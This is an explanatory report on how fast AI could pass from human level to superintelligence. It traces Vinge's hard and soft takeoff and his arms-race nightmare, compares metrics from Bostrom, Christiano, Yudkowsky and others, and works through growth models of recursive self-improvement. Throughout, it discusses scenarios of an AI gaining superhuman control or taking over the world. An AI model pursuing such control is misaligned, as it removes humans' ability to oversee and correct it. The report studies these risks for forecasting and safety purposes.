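# Hard and soft takeoff to superhuman AI: an arms race or a gradual transition

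## What Vinge meant by a hard and a soft takeoff

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), a takeoff is the passage from AI that roughly matches human researchers to AI far beyond all humans. A hard takeoff takes hours to weeks, while a soft takeoff takes decades. The length determines how much time people have to plan, notice problems and change course. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, drew the distinction in a few short paragraphs. He paired it with a worst case in which two nations race to build superhuman machines.

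### Good's argument and the Singularity

Vinge described superhuman intelligences as creatures who "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension" in *Superhuman Imagination*, a 2007 interview in Reason magazine. Such a creature might be a computer, which would make it a superhuman AI, or a person whom technology had greatly improved.

The idea that superhuman AI might arrive suddenly goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make,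 provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

The mechanism is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more. An intelligence explosion, in the strict sense, is recursive self-improvement in which each round brings faster progress than the last. Good's premises imply the recursion but don't obviously imply the acceleration, since a better machine may also face harder design problems. They also don't imply how long the process would take. His forecast for the twentieth century was about when the process would start (now called a timeline in the field), and one can be wrong about the start but right about the length, or the reverse.

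Vinge told *Reason* that he came to Good's paper late, probably in the 1990s, and found almost exactly his own idea in it. By then he was using the word "singularity" for the idea, as he had on a panel at an AI conference in 1982. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print. The mathematician Stan Ulam had already used the word when recalling a conversation with John von Neumann, describing accelerating technology as approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge's own Singularity had one specific cause, the creation of intelligence greater than human, and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

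Vinge used "singularity" to mean a point where the old rules stop holding, and after which events are harder to predict than the results of earlier inventions were. Some readers take the word to mean that something becomes infinite, which he repeatedly denied.

### The distinction, text by text

Vinge wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the essay that made the idea famous, for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In it he named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He was less precise about its speed. He wrote that the old rules might go "in the blink of an eye", that the change would probably come faster than any technical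 revolution so far, and that the event that set it off would probably be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers involved. He asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards, and answered that the human era would be over.

That is plainly a fast takeoff, but Vinge had not yet named it or contrasted it with a slower one. At the end of the essay's second part, he compared the Singularity to an avalanche, which a small thing can set off however large it is. He argued that people cannot prevent the Singularity, but because they start it, they have some freedom to arrange the initial conditions. In the 1993 *Whole Earth Review* version, he then admitted that nobody may know what the right nudge is. Ten years later, he inserted a discussion of hard and soft takeoffs between those two points.

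Vinge already had the terms in 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson collected commentaries on the essay and Vinge replied to each of them. One commentator, Max More, doubted that everything would change within hours, days or a few weeks of the first superhuman intelligence. Vinge answered that he had reasons for thinking the transition would be "superfast". He thought a slow transition, which he called a soft takeoff, would be far safer, and he hoped for it. He gave no figures for either.

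Vinge gave figures for both kinds of takeoff in notes he added to the essay in 2003, which the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* reprinted as Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (2013). In a hard takeoff, "the transition to superhuman control takes just a few hundred hours", or about one to three weeks. His model was "Blood Music", a story by Greg Bear. A soft takeoff takes decades, perhaps more than a century, and for this he pointed to the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Robot*. He wrote that whether foresight can make any difference may depend on the kind of takeoff. He thought a hard takeoff would be very difficult to plan for, while a soft one left room for planning and "thoughtful experimentation".

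Two years later, Vinge gave shorter times for both kinds of takeoff. His slides for a conference of computing professionals, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, put a hard takeoff at a few days or even a few hours, and a soft one at years. He thought years might be enough time to plan and to build up good feeling with the new entities. That September, his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* put a hard takeoff at "perhaps less than 100 hours" and added the condition that it come without obvious precursors. A soft takeoff still took years, and people might disagree about when it had begun and ended.

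The added condition of surprise changes the idea. A transition can be short without being a surprise, like a rocket launch on a known date, and a long one can still surprise people if nobody recognises the beginning. Vinge combined brevity and surprise because his images for a hard takeoff were avalanches and earthquakes, which are both short and surprising.

The entrepreneur David Orban interviewed Vinge in March 2008 and published the transcript after Vinge's death as *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024). In the interview, Vinge said a hard takeoff would take "about a hundred hours or so", and at one point he imagined it happening in an afternoon. He acknowledged that most of his friends who discussed the Singularity thought so fast a change terribly unlikely. He found it frightening and less implausible than they did, partly by analogy with how quickly early humans had outpaced other animals.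 He also recalled that Moravec objected to the word "singularity" when they first met in 1982. Moravec told him that the change would be smooth and intelligible to someone taking part in it, and that he intended "to ride that curve". Vinge granted that this might work if the transition took years, because people's own intelligence could grow along with the machines'.

Vinge followed this with an essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* the same year. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* introduced it with the claim that the Singularity would "probably" be a hard takeoff. In the passage Gizmodo quoted, Vinge described a research group whose experiment finally works and transforms the world within hours, but he argued only that this was possible, using "might" in the key sentence.

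The last of these texts is an undated interview with Richard Marshall for the magazine *3:AM*, from some time after Vinge's novel *The Children of the Sky* came out in 2011. Marshall suggested that a hard takeoff would take a hundred hours and a soft one years or "maybe even decades", and asked whether he had that right and which kind was more likely. Vinge neither confirmed nor corrected the durations, but said that which kind was likelier depended on the route. He thought a soft takeoff was plausible if humanity and the Internet together grew into something superhuman, and that the other routes might go either way.

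| Year | Source | Hard takeoff | Soft takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Vinge, notes to the essay | A few hundred hours | Decades, perhaps more than a century |
| April 2005 | Vinge, USENIX talk | A few days, or a few hours | Years |
| September 2005 | Vinge, Accelerating Change talk | Perhaps under 100 hours | Years |
| March 2008 | Orban, interview | About 100 hours | Years, or decades |
| After 2011 | Marshall, interview | 100 hours (Marshall's figure) | Years, maybe decades (Marshall's figure) |

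The change in Vinge's definition of a hard takeoff hardly matters, because nobody could draft a law or test a safety method in four days, and two weeks would not help much. The change in his definition of a soft takeoff matters more. A takeoff of four years is soft under the 2005 talks but neither hard nor soft under the 2003 notes, and its politics would be very different from those of a change spread over a century. This report therefore calls a takeoff that takes months to a few years an intermediate takeoff, and keeps "soft" for the decades that Vinge had in mind in 2003.

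Vinge also became less confident in a hard takeoff. In 1998 he thought the transition would be very fast, and in September 2005 he still gave reasons to grant a hard takeoff "plausibility -- even likelihood". By 2008 he said only that it was imaginable, and a few years later he said the takeoff might be hard or soft. He cites no new evidence for this shift, so it is probably better read as a change of emphasis than as a retraction.

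### What he wrote about racing

The arms race first appears in the 1998 replies. Vinge dismissed most disasters as too small to really derail technical progress, but he made an exception for a hard takeoff during an arms race. He asked the reader to imagine two states with military programs for superhuman intellect, each convinced that whoever gets there first will win the final victory. Each spies on the other with better and better technology, and the contest is compressed into "final hours where very big chances are taken". He thought that might be a real extinction event.

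In the 2003 notes, the two states run separate "manhattan projects", named after the American program that built the atomic bomb. Vinge suggested that the last few hours of the race might contain the equivalent of decades of human-level espionage, and that people might surrender all control and judgment to "some very destructive goals". He introduced this example as the form of hard takeoff that might be "most nightmarish", but his definition doesn't require a race, so a takeoff could be hard without any rival.

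Vinge made that explicit in September 2005, when he listed stories one might tell about a hard takeoff. In one, the takeoff was the "chaotic climax of a military arms race". In another it was the side effect of a random, innocent experiment, and in a third it was a marketing coup, perhaps an inadvertent one. The research group in the *IEEE Spectrum* essay has no competitor.

The role of the arms race varies across these accounts. In 1998 the hard takeoff happens *during* an arms race, which could be a coincidence of timing. In 2003 it is one "arising from" an arms race. In the later *3:AM* interview, Vinge told Marshall that whether most routes turn out hard or soft may depend on "whether the context is a military arms race". This is a stronger causal claim than the 2003 notes contain, since it suggests that rivalry between armed states may be what makes a takeoff hard. Vinge qualified it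 with a "perhaps" and gave no argument for it.

Vinge did not say in these essays, talks and interviews that his racing nations would skip their safety tests, or that companies would set a calmer pace in his soft takeoff. The closest he came on safety was the "very big chances" of 1998, together with a remark in the 1993 essay about building rules into a superhuman mind. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so human competition would favor the more dangerous models. That argument is about which machines people choose to build, and it leaves open whether they test them.

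Surprisingly, Vinge connected companies with a *hard* takeoff, since he listed a marketing coup among its causes. He did write warmly about corporations in a 1996 essay that he attached to his replies to Hanson's commentators. But that essay was about how minds might compete after the Singularity, with the losers' knowledge surviving as it often does when a firm fails, and it did not discuss the pace of a takeoff. His examples of a soft takeoff were Moravec, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the Internet.

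### Speed, driver and care

In Vinge's 2003 nightmare, two rival states drive a takeoff that lasts a few hundred hours, and control and judgment are given up at the end. The story is gripping partly because the speed, the rivalry and the lack of care each seem to lead to the others. Vinge's own variations show that they can occur separately.

A takeoff that begins with an innocent experiment can take the same few days, with nobody racing. A race can also last much longer than the takeoff that ends it. In the 1998 version, the two programs may have been spying on each other for years before the contest shrinks to hours. If so, the rivalry has its effect mostly before the takeoff starts, in what each side has built and how much it has left unchecked. Whether it also shortens the takeoff is a separate question.

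How carefully people manage a takeoff also depends only loosely on its speed. In the September 2005 slides, Vinge hoped that researchers who had amplified their own intelligence could keep up with events. He conceded that this "might not slow the transition", but it could still bring some thought and control to it, even in a fast takeoff. In 1998 he called a soft takeoff far safer, and in 2003 much more amenable to planning. But people may not use the chance to plan, and they have sometimes wasted decades they had to prepare for something.

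That leaves speed, which is hard to pin down even though it comes with a number. The 2003 definition times a transition to superhuman *control*, which is different from ability. A machine could be far more capable than any human for years before it ran anything, or it could take over some institutions while it was still worse than people at much else. Vinge never said which event marks the start of the transition, so "a few hundred hours" could describe the final stretch of a change that, counted from an earlier point, had been going on for decades.

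## Ways of measuring how fast a takeoff is

Timing a takeoff requires choosing a start event and an end event. Vinge chose only an end event. Later writers chose other events, and some used a test other than elapsed time, so the same history can be fast under one definition and slow under another.

### Calendar time from human level to superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff speed in calendar time. The takeoff starts when the most advanced machine roughly matches a representative human adult who has the information sources and tools of a developed country. It ends at "strong superintelligence", when a machine is vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. Bostrom fixed the human side of both comparisons at its 2014 level, so later gains in human ability don't change either threshold.

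*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on speed, describes two markers between human-level AI and superintelligence. One is the point where a single system is as capable as the whole of human civilization. The other is the "crossover", after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. The guide uses Google to show how far an organization can be from a crossover. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent half a percent of their working hours searching, the staff would save 0.05% of their time. Their next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast.

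Bostrom sorted takeoffs into three classes by how long they last, and described what people could still do during each:

- **Fast** (minutes, hours or days): people can only carry out plans they made beforehand.
- **Moderate** (months or years): they can use the institutions and security systems they already have, but have no time to build new ones.
- **Slow** (decades or centuries): they can train new experts, negotiate treaties and try one approach after another.

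The classes leave a gap between "days" and "months". A takeoff of six weeks falls in it, and Vinge's hard takeoff of one to three weeks is at its edge. Dating the start of a takeoff is a bigger problem. Computers passed people at arithmetic and chess long before they could hold a conversation, so there may be no single day on which a machine reaches human level.

### The order of two economic doublings

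Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test in 2018 that doesn't require anyone to recognize human-level AI. It uses world output, the total value of what the world's economy produces in a year. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling starts. If the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling, the takeoff is fast. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, noted that many people had adopted the test, and argued that they shouldn't have.

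World output normally grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling it in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling it in one year requires 100%. So even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would be far faster than any growth in the economic record. Kokotajlo recalls that Christiano compared a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed.

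The discussion attached to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* includes a simple model of successive doublings in world output. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so that world output is the sum of human and AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year while human output stays at one unit. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output, because the total then goes from two units to four. Four years earlier, AI output was only 1/81 of a unit, so the total rose from about 1.01 units to 2. That is slightly less than a doubling, but ordinary growth of 3% a year in human output would make up the difference. The takeoff therefore only just counts as slow, with a four-year doubling finishing as the first one-year doubling begins.

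If AI output grows tenfold every year instead, the first one-year doubling of the economy begins when AI output is an eighth of human output. In the four years before that, the economy has grown by about a quarter, including ordinary growth. This is well short of doubling, so the takeoff is fast. In this model, a takeoff is fast by Christiano's test if AI output more than roughly triples each year, and slow otherwise.

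The test depends only on the order of the doublings, so it doesn't measure the time between them. A takeoff counts as slow whether the one-year doubling comes immediately after the four-year one or thirty years later. Nobody can apply the test until the one-year doubling has happened, and it gives no answer if growth levels off at, say, 50% a year or if a catastrophe ends the economy first.

### A jump inside one project

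Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, was interested in a sudden jump by a single system, which he called "FOOM". He debated it with Robin Hanson in 2008 on their shared blog. Hanson's *What Core Argument?* (2008) summed up the claim as one AI growing in roughly a week from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. Hanson guessed that this meant about sixty doublings of its capability.

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson the next day with a list of his own positions, which did not require the takeoff to happen within a week. He measured it from the point when an AI can improve itself strongly and sustainably, probably well before it could write its own textbook on AI theory, to the point when it nears the limits of the hardware it already has. He expected this jump to be fast by human standards, but said that one lasting two years would still support his argument, because human timescales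 are an odd way to measure a machine's progress. A processor running at two billion cycles a second completes about 10<sup>15</sup> steps in a week and 10<sup>19</sup> in a century, so the range from what people consider very fast to very slow covers only four powers of ten.

Yudkowsky insisted that the jump was local, happening inside one project while the rest of the world stays roughly where it was. Hanson objected that if a two-year jump became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that they were still talking about a local jump, and that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

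*Foom & Doom 1* describes a typical recent version of this scenario, in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or maybe months, using very little computing power. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate has taken place, defines a hard takeoff as an abrupt, local increase in capability over "minutes, days, or months", and a soft takeoff as one that takes years or decades. By these definitions an eight-month takeoff is hard, but Vinge would not have called it that.

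### Milestones in AI research

Recent forecasters have tried to replace "human level" with events that one could actually check. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting group's simulation of AI progress, uses five:

- An *Automated Coder* can do all the coding in a company's effort to build general AI, and so could replace its whole coding staff.
- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* can do all of the research too. For this it needs the "research taste" of the best human researcher, which is the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.
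- A *Superintelligent AI Researcher* is ahead of the company's best human researcher by twice the distance between that person and the company's median researcher.
- A *Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI* is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is roughly everything people do at a desk.
- An *artificial superintelligence* is ahead of the best humans by twice the distance between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

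The group gives the probability that one milestone follows another within a certain time, such as a year from Automated Coder to superintelligence. This makes it clear what a forecast covers, and it means that two forecasts of "takeoff" can differ by months or years just because one starts with the coder and the other with the researcher. One weakness of the definitions is that "twice the distance" needs a scale of ability with units, and nobody has a good one for most desk work. The group also says that its step from research ability to general ability is very rough.

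Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures takeoff from a lower starting point. It uses the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. Firms may not have automated any of these tasks when the period begins. Davidson explained in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* that he expected AI to automate AI research before the wider economy, so AI may already be doing a large share of AI research by then.

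*Redefining Fast Takeoff* proposes measuring a takeoff by how much useful AI safety work gets done between human-level and superhuman AI, rather than by the number of days. If better tools made every computer scientist a hundred times as effective, they could do about two years of work at the present rate in one week. A takeoff of a few days might then be fully under control. This measure is closer to what people care about than calendar time, but it is much harder to apply because it requires estimating how much AI helps with safety work. AI may help less with safety work than with making AI more capable.

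### Start date, smoothness and scope

People often confuse the speed of a takeoff with its timeline, the forecast of when it will start. A prediction made in 2000 that human-level AI would arrive in 2028 and superintelligence a year later would have had a long timeline and a short takeoff. The same prediction made in 2026 has a short timeline and the same one-year takeoff. However, the start date may affect the speed, and *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow takeoff is more likely if it begins soon.

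Smoothness causes more confusion, partly because of Christiano's choice of words. Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, complained that "slow" had come to mean "without sudden jumps", while most people take it to mean that there will be more time. Raemon suspected that a smooth takeoff would usually take *less* calendar time than a sharp one, because AI would help with AI research throughout a smooth takeoff but only near the end of a sharp one. Raemon feared that the term would mislead policymakers, and preferred "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard".

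A change can be both continuous and very fast. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes a curve on which capability grows at a rate equal to its size times the logarithm of its size. If it starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. The curve has no jumps and never becomes infinite in finite time. But the unit could be a day or a decade, so the shape alone doesn't determine how long people have. A takeoff could also be slow and full of jumps, for example if it advanced by one big breakthrough every ten years.

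The third question is how much of the world takes off, which matters a great deal for who ends up with power. Bostrom listed it separately from speed, asking what fraction of the world economy would take part. Yudkowsky's jump involves one project, while Christiano's test measures only the whole economy. A two-year takeoff could stay within one company that kept its secrets, and a two-week takeoff could happen in four companies at once if all four were close to the starting point.

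### An invented takeoff, with dates

Suppose that on 1 March 2030 one company's AI matches the best human researchers at every part of AI research. On 1 December 2030 the company's newest system is better than any human at everything one can do on a computer. World output doubles between the start of 2031 and the end of 2034. Growth keeps accelerating, and world output doubles during 2037 alone.

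| Measure | What it looks at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 2003 | Hours or decades until superhuman control | Neither hard nor soft |
| Bostrom | Time from human level to strong superintelligence | Moderate |
| Christiano | Whether a four-year doubling comes before a one-year doubling | Slow |
| Yudkowsky | A fast jump inside one project | Fits, if the AI mostly improved itself |
| LessWrong | Calendar time and locality | Hard |
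| AI Futures Project | Time from Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | Nine months at most |

The nine months come to about 6,600 hours, far longer than Vinge's hard takeoff of a few hundred hours and far shorter than his soft takeoff of decades, so the takeoff is intermediate by his measure. Bostrom's measure would give a period longer than nine months, because it starts when the AI matches a typical adult, which presumably happened before it matched the best researchers, and ends when the AI far surpasses all of humanity together. The takeoff is still moderate by his definition as long as the total comes to months or years.

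These results don't contradict each other. Two forecasters could agree on the date of every event and still disagree about whether the takeoff was slow.

### Fast in the laboratory and slow outside

In a variant of this scenario, one date changes. The company's AI matches the best researchers on 1 March 2030 and passes all humans at computer work on 15 March. Other firms still have to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and build factories, so world output follows the same path as before.

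The AI Futures Project's interval shrinks from nine months to two weeks. Bostrom's measure also includes the steps before and after that interval. If each of them also takes two weeks, the total is about six weeks, which falls between his fast and moderate classes. Vinge's definition depends on whether the machine gains control, so if the company keeps it contained for years, the transition he was timing isn't over. By Christiano's test, the takeoff is still slow, even though nobody outside the company had time to react.

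Kokotajlo thought this sort of mismatch was quite likely. He cared about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and he gave several reasons why it could come before economic growth picks up. One is that an AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could be worth it as the power behind a political faction, but automating ordinary jobs requires AI that is cheaper than the workers. He also pointed out that European empires controlled the oceans and most of the Americas by 1700, while world growth didn't really pick up until around 1850, though he warned against relying heavily on the analogy.

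He then described two cases in which the test gives the wrong answer, one in each direction. In the first, a government and a leading company pool the country's big computing centers and build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI quickly outmaneuvers its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy at once. World output therefore doubles in four years before it doubles in one, which is a slow takeoff under Christiano's test. In the second, everyone has watched AI improve for years and is already alarmed, but products take years to spread. By the time they do, far better technology exists, and growth goes from 3% to 300% a year without stopping at 30%, which is a fast takeoff under the test.

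Some evidence suggests that output lags behind invention. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Matthew Barnett quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who wrote that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer can at first *reduce* output, because firms have to pay for restructuring. Surveys suggest that AI researchers expect a lag too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which AI models mostly drafted under human direction, separates what AI can do from its deployment and from the transformation of society. It cites a 2023 survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Question wording could shift answers by ten to fifteen years, far too little to explain the 69-year gap. But the two dates come from separate questions,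 and the respondents may never have compared them.

Christiano told Kokotajlo that he still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return. He thought AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so firms could put them to use in the months or years before much better versions appeared. The disagreement is therefore largely about how long firms take to adopt new systems and how long the takeoff lasts. If adoption takes three years and the takeoff lasts nine months, the takeoff can't show up in world output until it is over. If adoption takes three months, world output might be a reasonable measure of the takeoff.

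Kokotajlo defines takeoff speed by conditions before the point of no return, not by elapsed time. He would call a takeoff slower to the extent that, in that period, there are smaller failures to learn from, AI systems are diverse, people are worried about the risk, many projects share the progress, and the world has already become strange. He accepted that this is imprecise, but preferred refining the right concept to starting from a precise definition of the wrong one.

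These are worth knowing about a takeoff, but I think "slow" is the wrong word for them. A two-week takeoff that people saw coming could score better than a ten-year one they ignored. If a slow takeoff is defined as having plenty of warning and widespread concern, then the claim that slow takeoffs are safer is nearly true by definition, and no evidence about speed could count against it.

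## The argument that AI could improve itself very quickly

Whichever way one measures a takeoff, someone who expects it to take a few hundred hours needs to explain the speed. The usual explanation is recursive self-improvement, and it rests on four premises:

- AI systems can do the work of AI research.
- Better AI systems do more of that work, or do it better.
- The gain from better researchers outruns the growing difficulty of the problems that remain.
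- Each round of improvement can be short.

AI already does parts of AI research. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that AI has found better algorithms for training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and that it helps write the code and run the experiments for new AI systems. But the argument depends on AI doing nearly all of the research. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, even infinitely fast machines make the whole process only ten times faster.

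If AI can do all of AI research, and better AI does it better, whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly the problems get harder. Whether it accelerates within weeks depends on how long each round of improvement takes. Vinge argued mostly by analogy that progress would be very fast.

### Early humans and a computer worm

In his 1993 essay, Vinge compared the Singularity to the rise of humans among the animals. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection lets them. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems "thousands of times faster than natural selection could". Vinge thought that machines able to run such trials much faster would be as far beyond us as we are beyond other animals. He told Orban in 2008 that he was thinking of Palaeolithic hunters, well before farming. Evolution can adapt one species to hunt another, but these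 hunters could learn to hunt a new animal far more quickly.

The analogy shows that a new kind of mind can change the world at its own pace, and that existing creatures may be unable to keep up. If the same ratio applied to AI, a century of human progress would take about 290 hours at 3,000 times the speed, which is close to Vinge's number. But there is no particular reason to expect the same ratio. Thinking and natural selection are different processes, while an AI researcher would do the same sort of work as a human one and would still have to wait for some experiments to finish. Early humans also spread over tens of thousands of years without redesigning their own brains, so their rise isn't an example of recursive self-improvement.

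Vinge's other analogy was the Slammer worm, malicious software that hit the Internet in January 2003. He recalled studies concluding that the worm took about twenty minutes to reach nearly every machine it could infect. He saw this as "a small amount of support" for the idea that a superhuman intelligence running on a network could bootstrap itself in an afternoon.

Slammer is good evidence that software can spread an ability it already has around the world before anyone reacts. It tells us little about how quickly a system could gain a new ability, because the worm didn't improve as it spread. It copied itself to existing computers that shared a known flaw until it ran out of targets. Fast spread still matters under Vinge's definition, which times the transition to superhuman control. An AI that had taken ten years to become superhuman might need only a day to get onto most of the world's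 computers.

### The growth equation

Recent work on the subject mostly uses an equation from the economics of growth:

dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>

Here A is a measure of how capable AI is, dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, k is a constant that sets the units, and r is the returns parameter. If r is 0, A rises by the same amount every year. If r is 1, it rises by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. If r is above 1, the percentage keeps rising.

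Each doubling of A takes 2<sup>1−r</sup> times as long as the one before. When r is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by the same fraction, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The curve then has a vertical asymptote, a date at which A would be infinite. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field literally expects A to become infinite. The claim is that the curve might fit well for a while, just as an exponential fits the early growth of a population that later runs out of food.

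The value of r comes from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ, at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort, since two teams working at once will do some of the same work. The exponent β, above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25 as its middle values for AI software. With these values, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 52% faster. If the number of human researchers stays the same, r is 1 − β, or 0.75, and each doubling of A takes 19% longer than the last.

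Now let AI systems replace the staff, and let A measure their efficiency, meaning how many AI researchers a company can run on a given amount of compute. If compute is C, the number of researchers is L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

so with compute held fixed, r = 1 + λ − β. In the example, r goes from 0.75 to 1.35. Ideas are exactly as hard to find as before, but every improvement now also adds researchers, and this adds λ to the exponent. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. This explains why people who study the question care so much about *full* automation: the same field can slow down with a human staff and speed up with an AI one.

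In this version, A is the amount of research labor. Ord points out that the model therefore describes a labor explosion, in which a company gets more and more copies of the same mind. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter. In 1993 Vinge made a similar distinction between "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind running faster, and a "strong" kind that differs in quality. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would produce any human insight. If not, r could be well above 1 for years without leading to the kind of mind Vinge worried about.

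### Ten doublings

Suppose the first doubling of A takes six months. Ten doublings multiply A by about a thousand, and the time they take depends heavily on r:

| r | Tenth doubling | Last five doublings | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 21 months | 81 months | 121 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 30 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 1.7 months | 12 months | 35 months |
| 2 | 9 hours | 265 hours | 12 months |

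At r = 2 the takeoff is either intermediate or hard, depending on which doubling counts as its start. Measured from the first doubling, it lasts a year. Measured from the sixth, it lasts eleven days, which is within Vinge's few hundred hours. Vinge never named a starting event, so his definition doesn't settle which is right. But people would have seen progress keep speeding up for more than eleven months before those eleven days, so the takeoff would not meet his 2005 condition that a hard takeoff comes without obvious precursors.

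A value of r only slightly above 1 doesn't produce a takeoff this fast. At r = 1.2, A still has a vertical asymptote about 46 months after the start, but the first doubling to take less than 300 hours is the twenty-first, and by then A has already risen a millionfold. Some limit on hardware, data or the algorithms themselves might well stop the process before that point. A hard takeoff requires either r far above 1 or a very short first doubling, although most of the attention goes to whether r is above 1 at all.

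### What recent models predict

Davidson and Houlden start their simulation when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They guess that this 900-fold increase in research labor would make software progress only about eight times faster, with a range from 2 to 32, because the AI researchers would duplicate each other's work and would still need compute for their experiments. They assume software has recently been doubling about every three months, so at eight times the speed it would double in about eleven days.

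They report a median of 1.2 for r, which is λ times the share of progress due to labor, divided by β. The exponent in the growth equation is a different quantity. With labor responsible for half of progress, the same medians put the exponent at 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 1.05. The exponent exceeds 1 whenever r does, but at 1.05 each doubling is only about 3% shorter than the last. In their typical run, ten doublings take a bit over three months. Most of that speed comes from the initial eightfold jump, and the feedback loop adds little.

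Davidson and Houlden convert their simulations into years of AI progress at recent rates:

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

They think 30 years of progress in one year would need either implausibly large gains in efficiency or a major change in how AI works. They describe their forecast as a middle view, more conservative than Bostrom's, who found a transition of days or weeks plausible. In this report's terms, it is an intermediate takeoff.

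The paper calls its model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warns against trusting more than one digit of the results. Its range for the ratio, 0.4 to 3.6, includes scenarios where progress slows down after the initial jump. Some of its assumptions are cautious, notably that compute doesn't grow at all. But it also assumes that nobody pauses to understand what the AI has done, check that it is safe, or assess legal risk, so the forecast is closer to how fast a company could go than to how fast it would.

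Software is also only one of the things AI could improve. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops would sustain acceleration on its own: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip designs and manufacturing technology, and 80% for producing more chips. This complicates the case for a hard takeoff, because the loops most likely to keep accelerating involve factories and machine tools, and are the least likely to complete a cycle in a few days.

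*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such loops in one model, where research in each sector raises the productivity of research in others and higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of research elsewhere produces a vertical asymptote, where growth becomes infinite, within six years.

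### Improvement comes in rounds

The idea of a vertical asymptote predates this literature. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined AI systems taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next takes one year, because the AI researchers now think twice as fast. The one after that takes six months, and so on. The doubling times add up to four years, at which point computers would be infinitely fast. This is the growth equation with r = 2.

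Moravec, the roboticist whose smooth curve Vinge cited as a soft takeoff, reached the same result with a different argument. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he assumed that each fixed addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. If a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers create the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their speed V, then dV/dt = V<sup>2</sup>, and speed becomes infinite in finite time.

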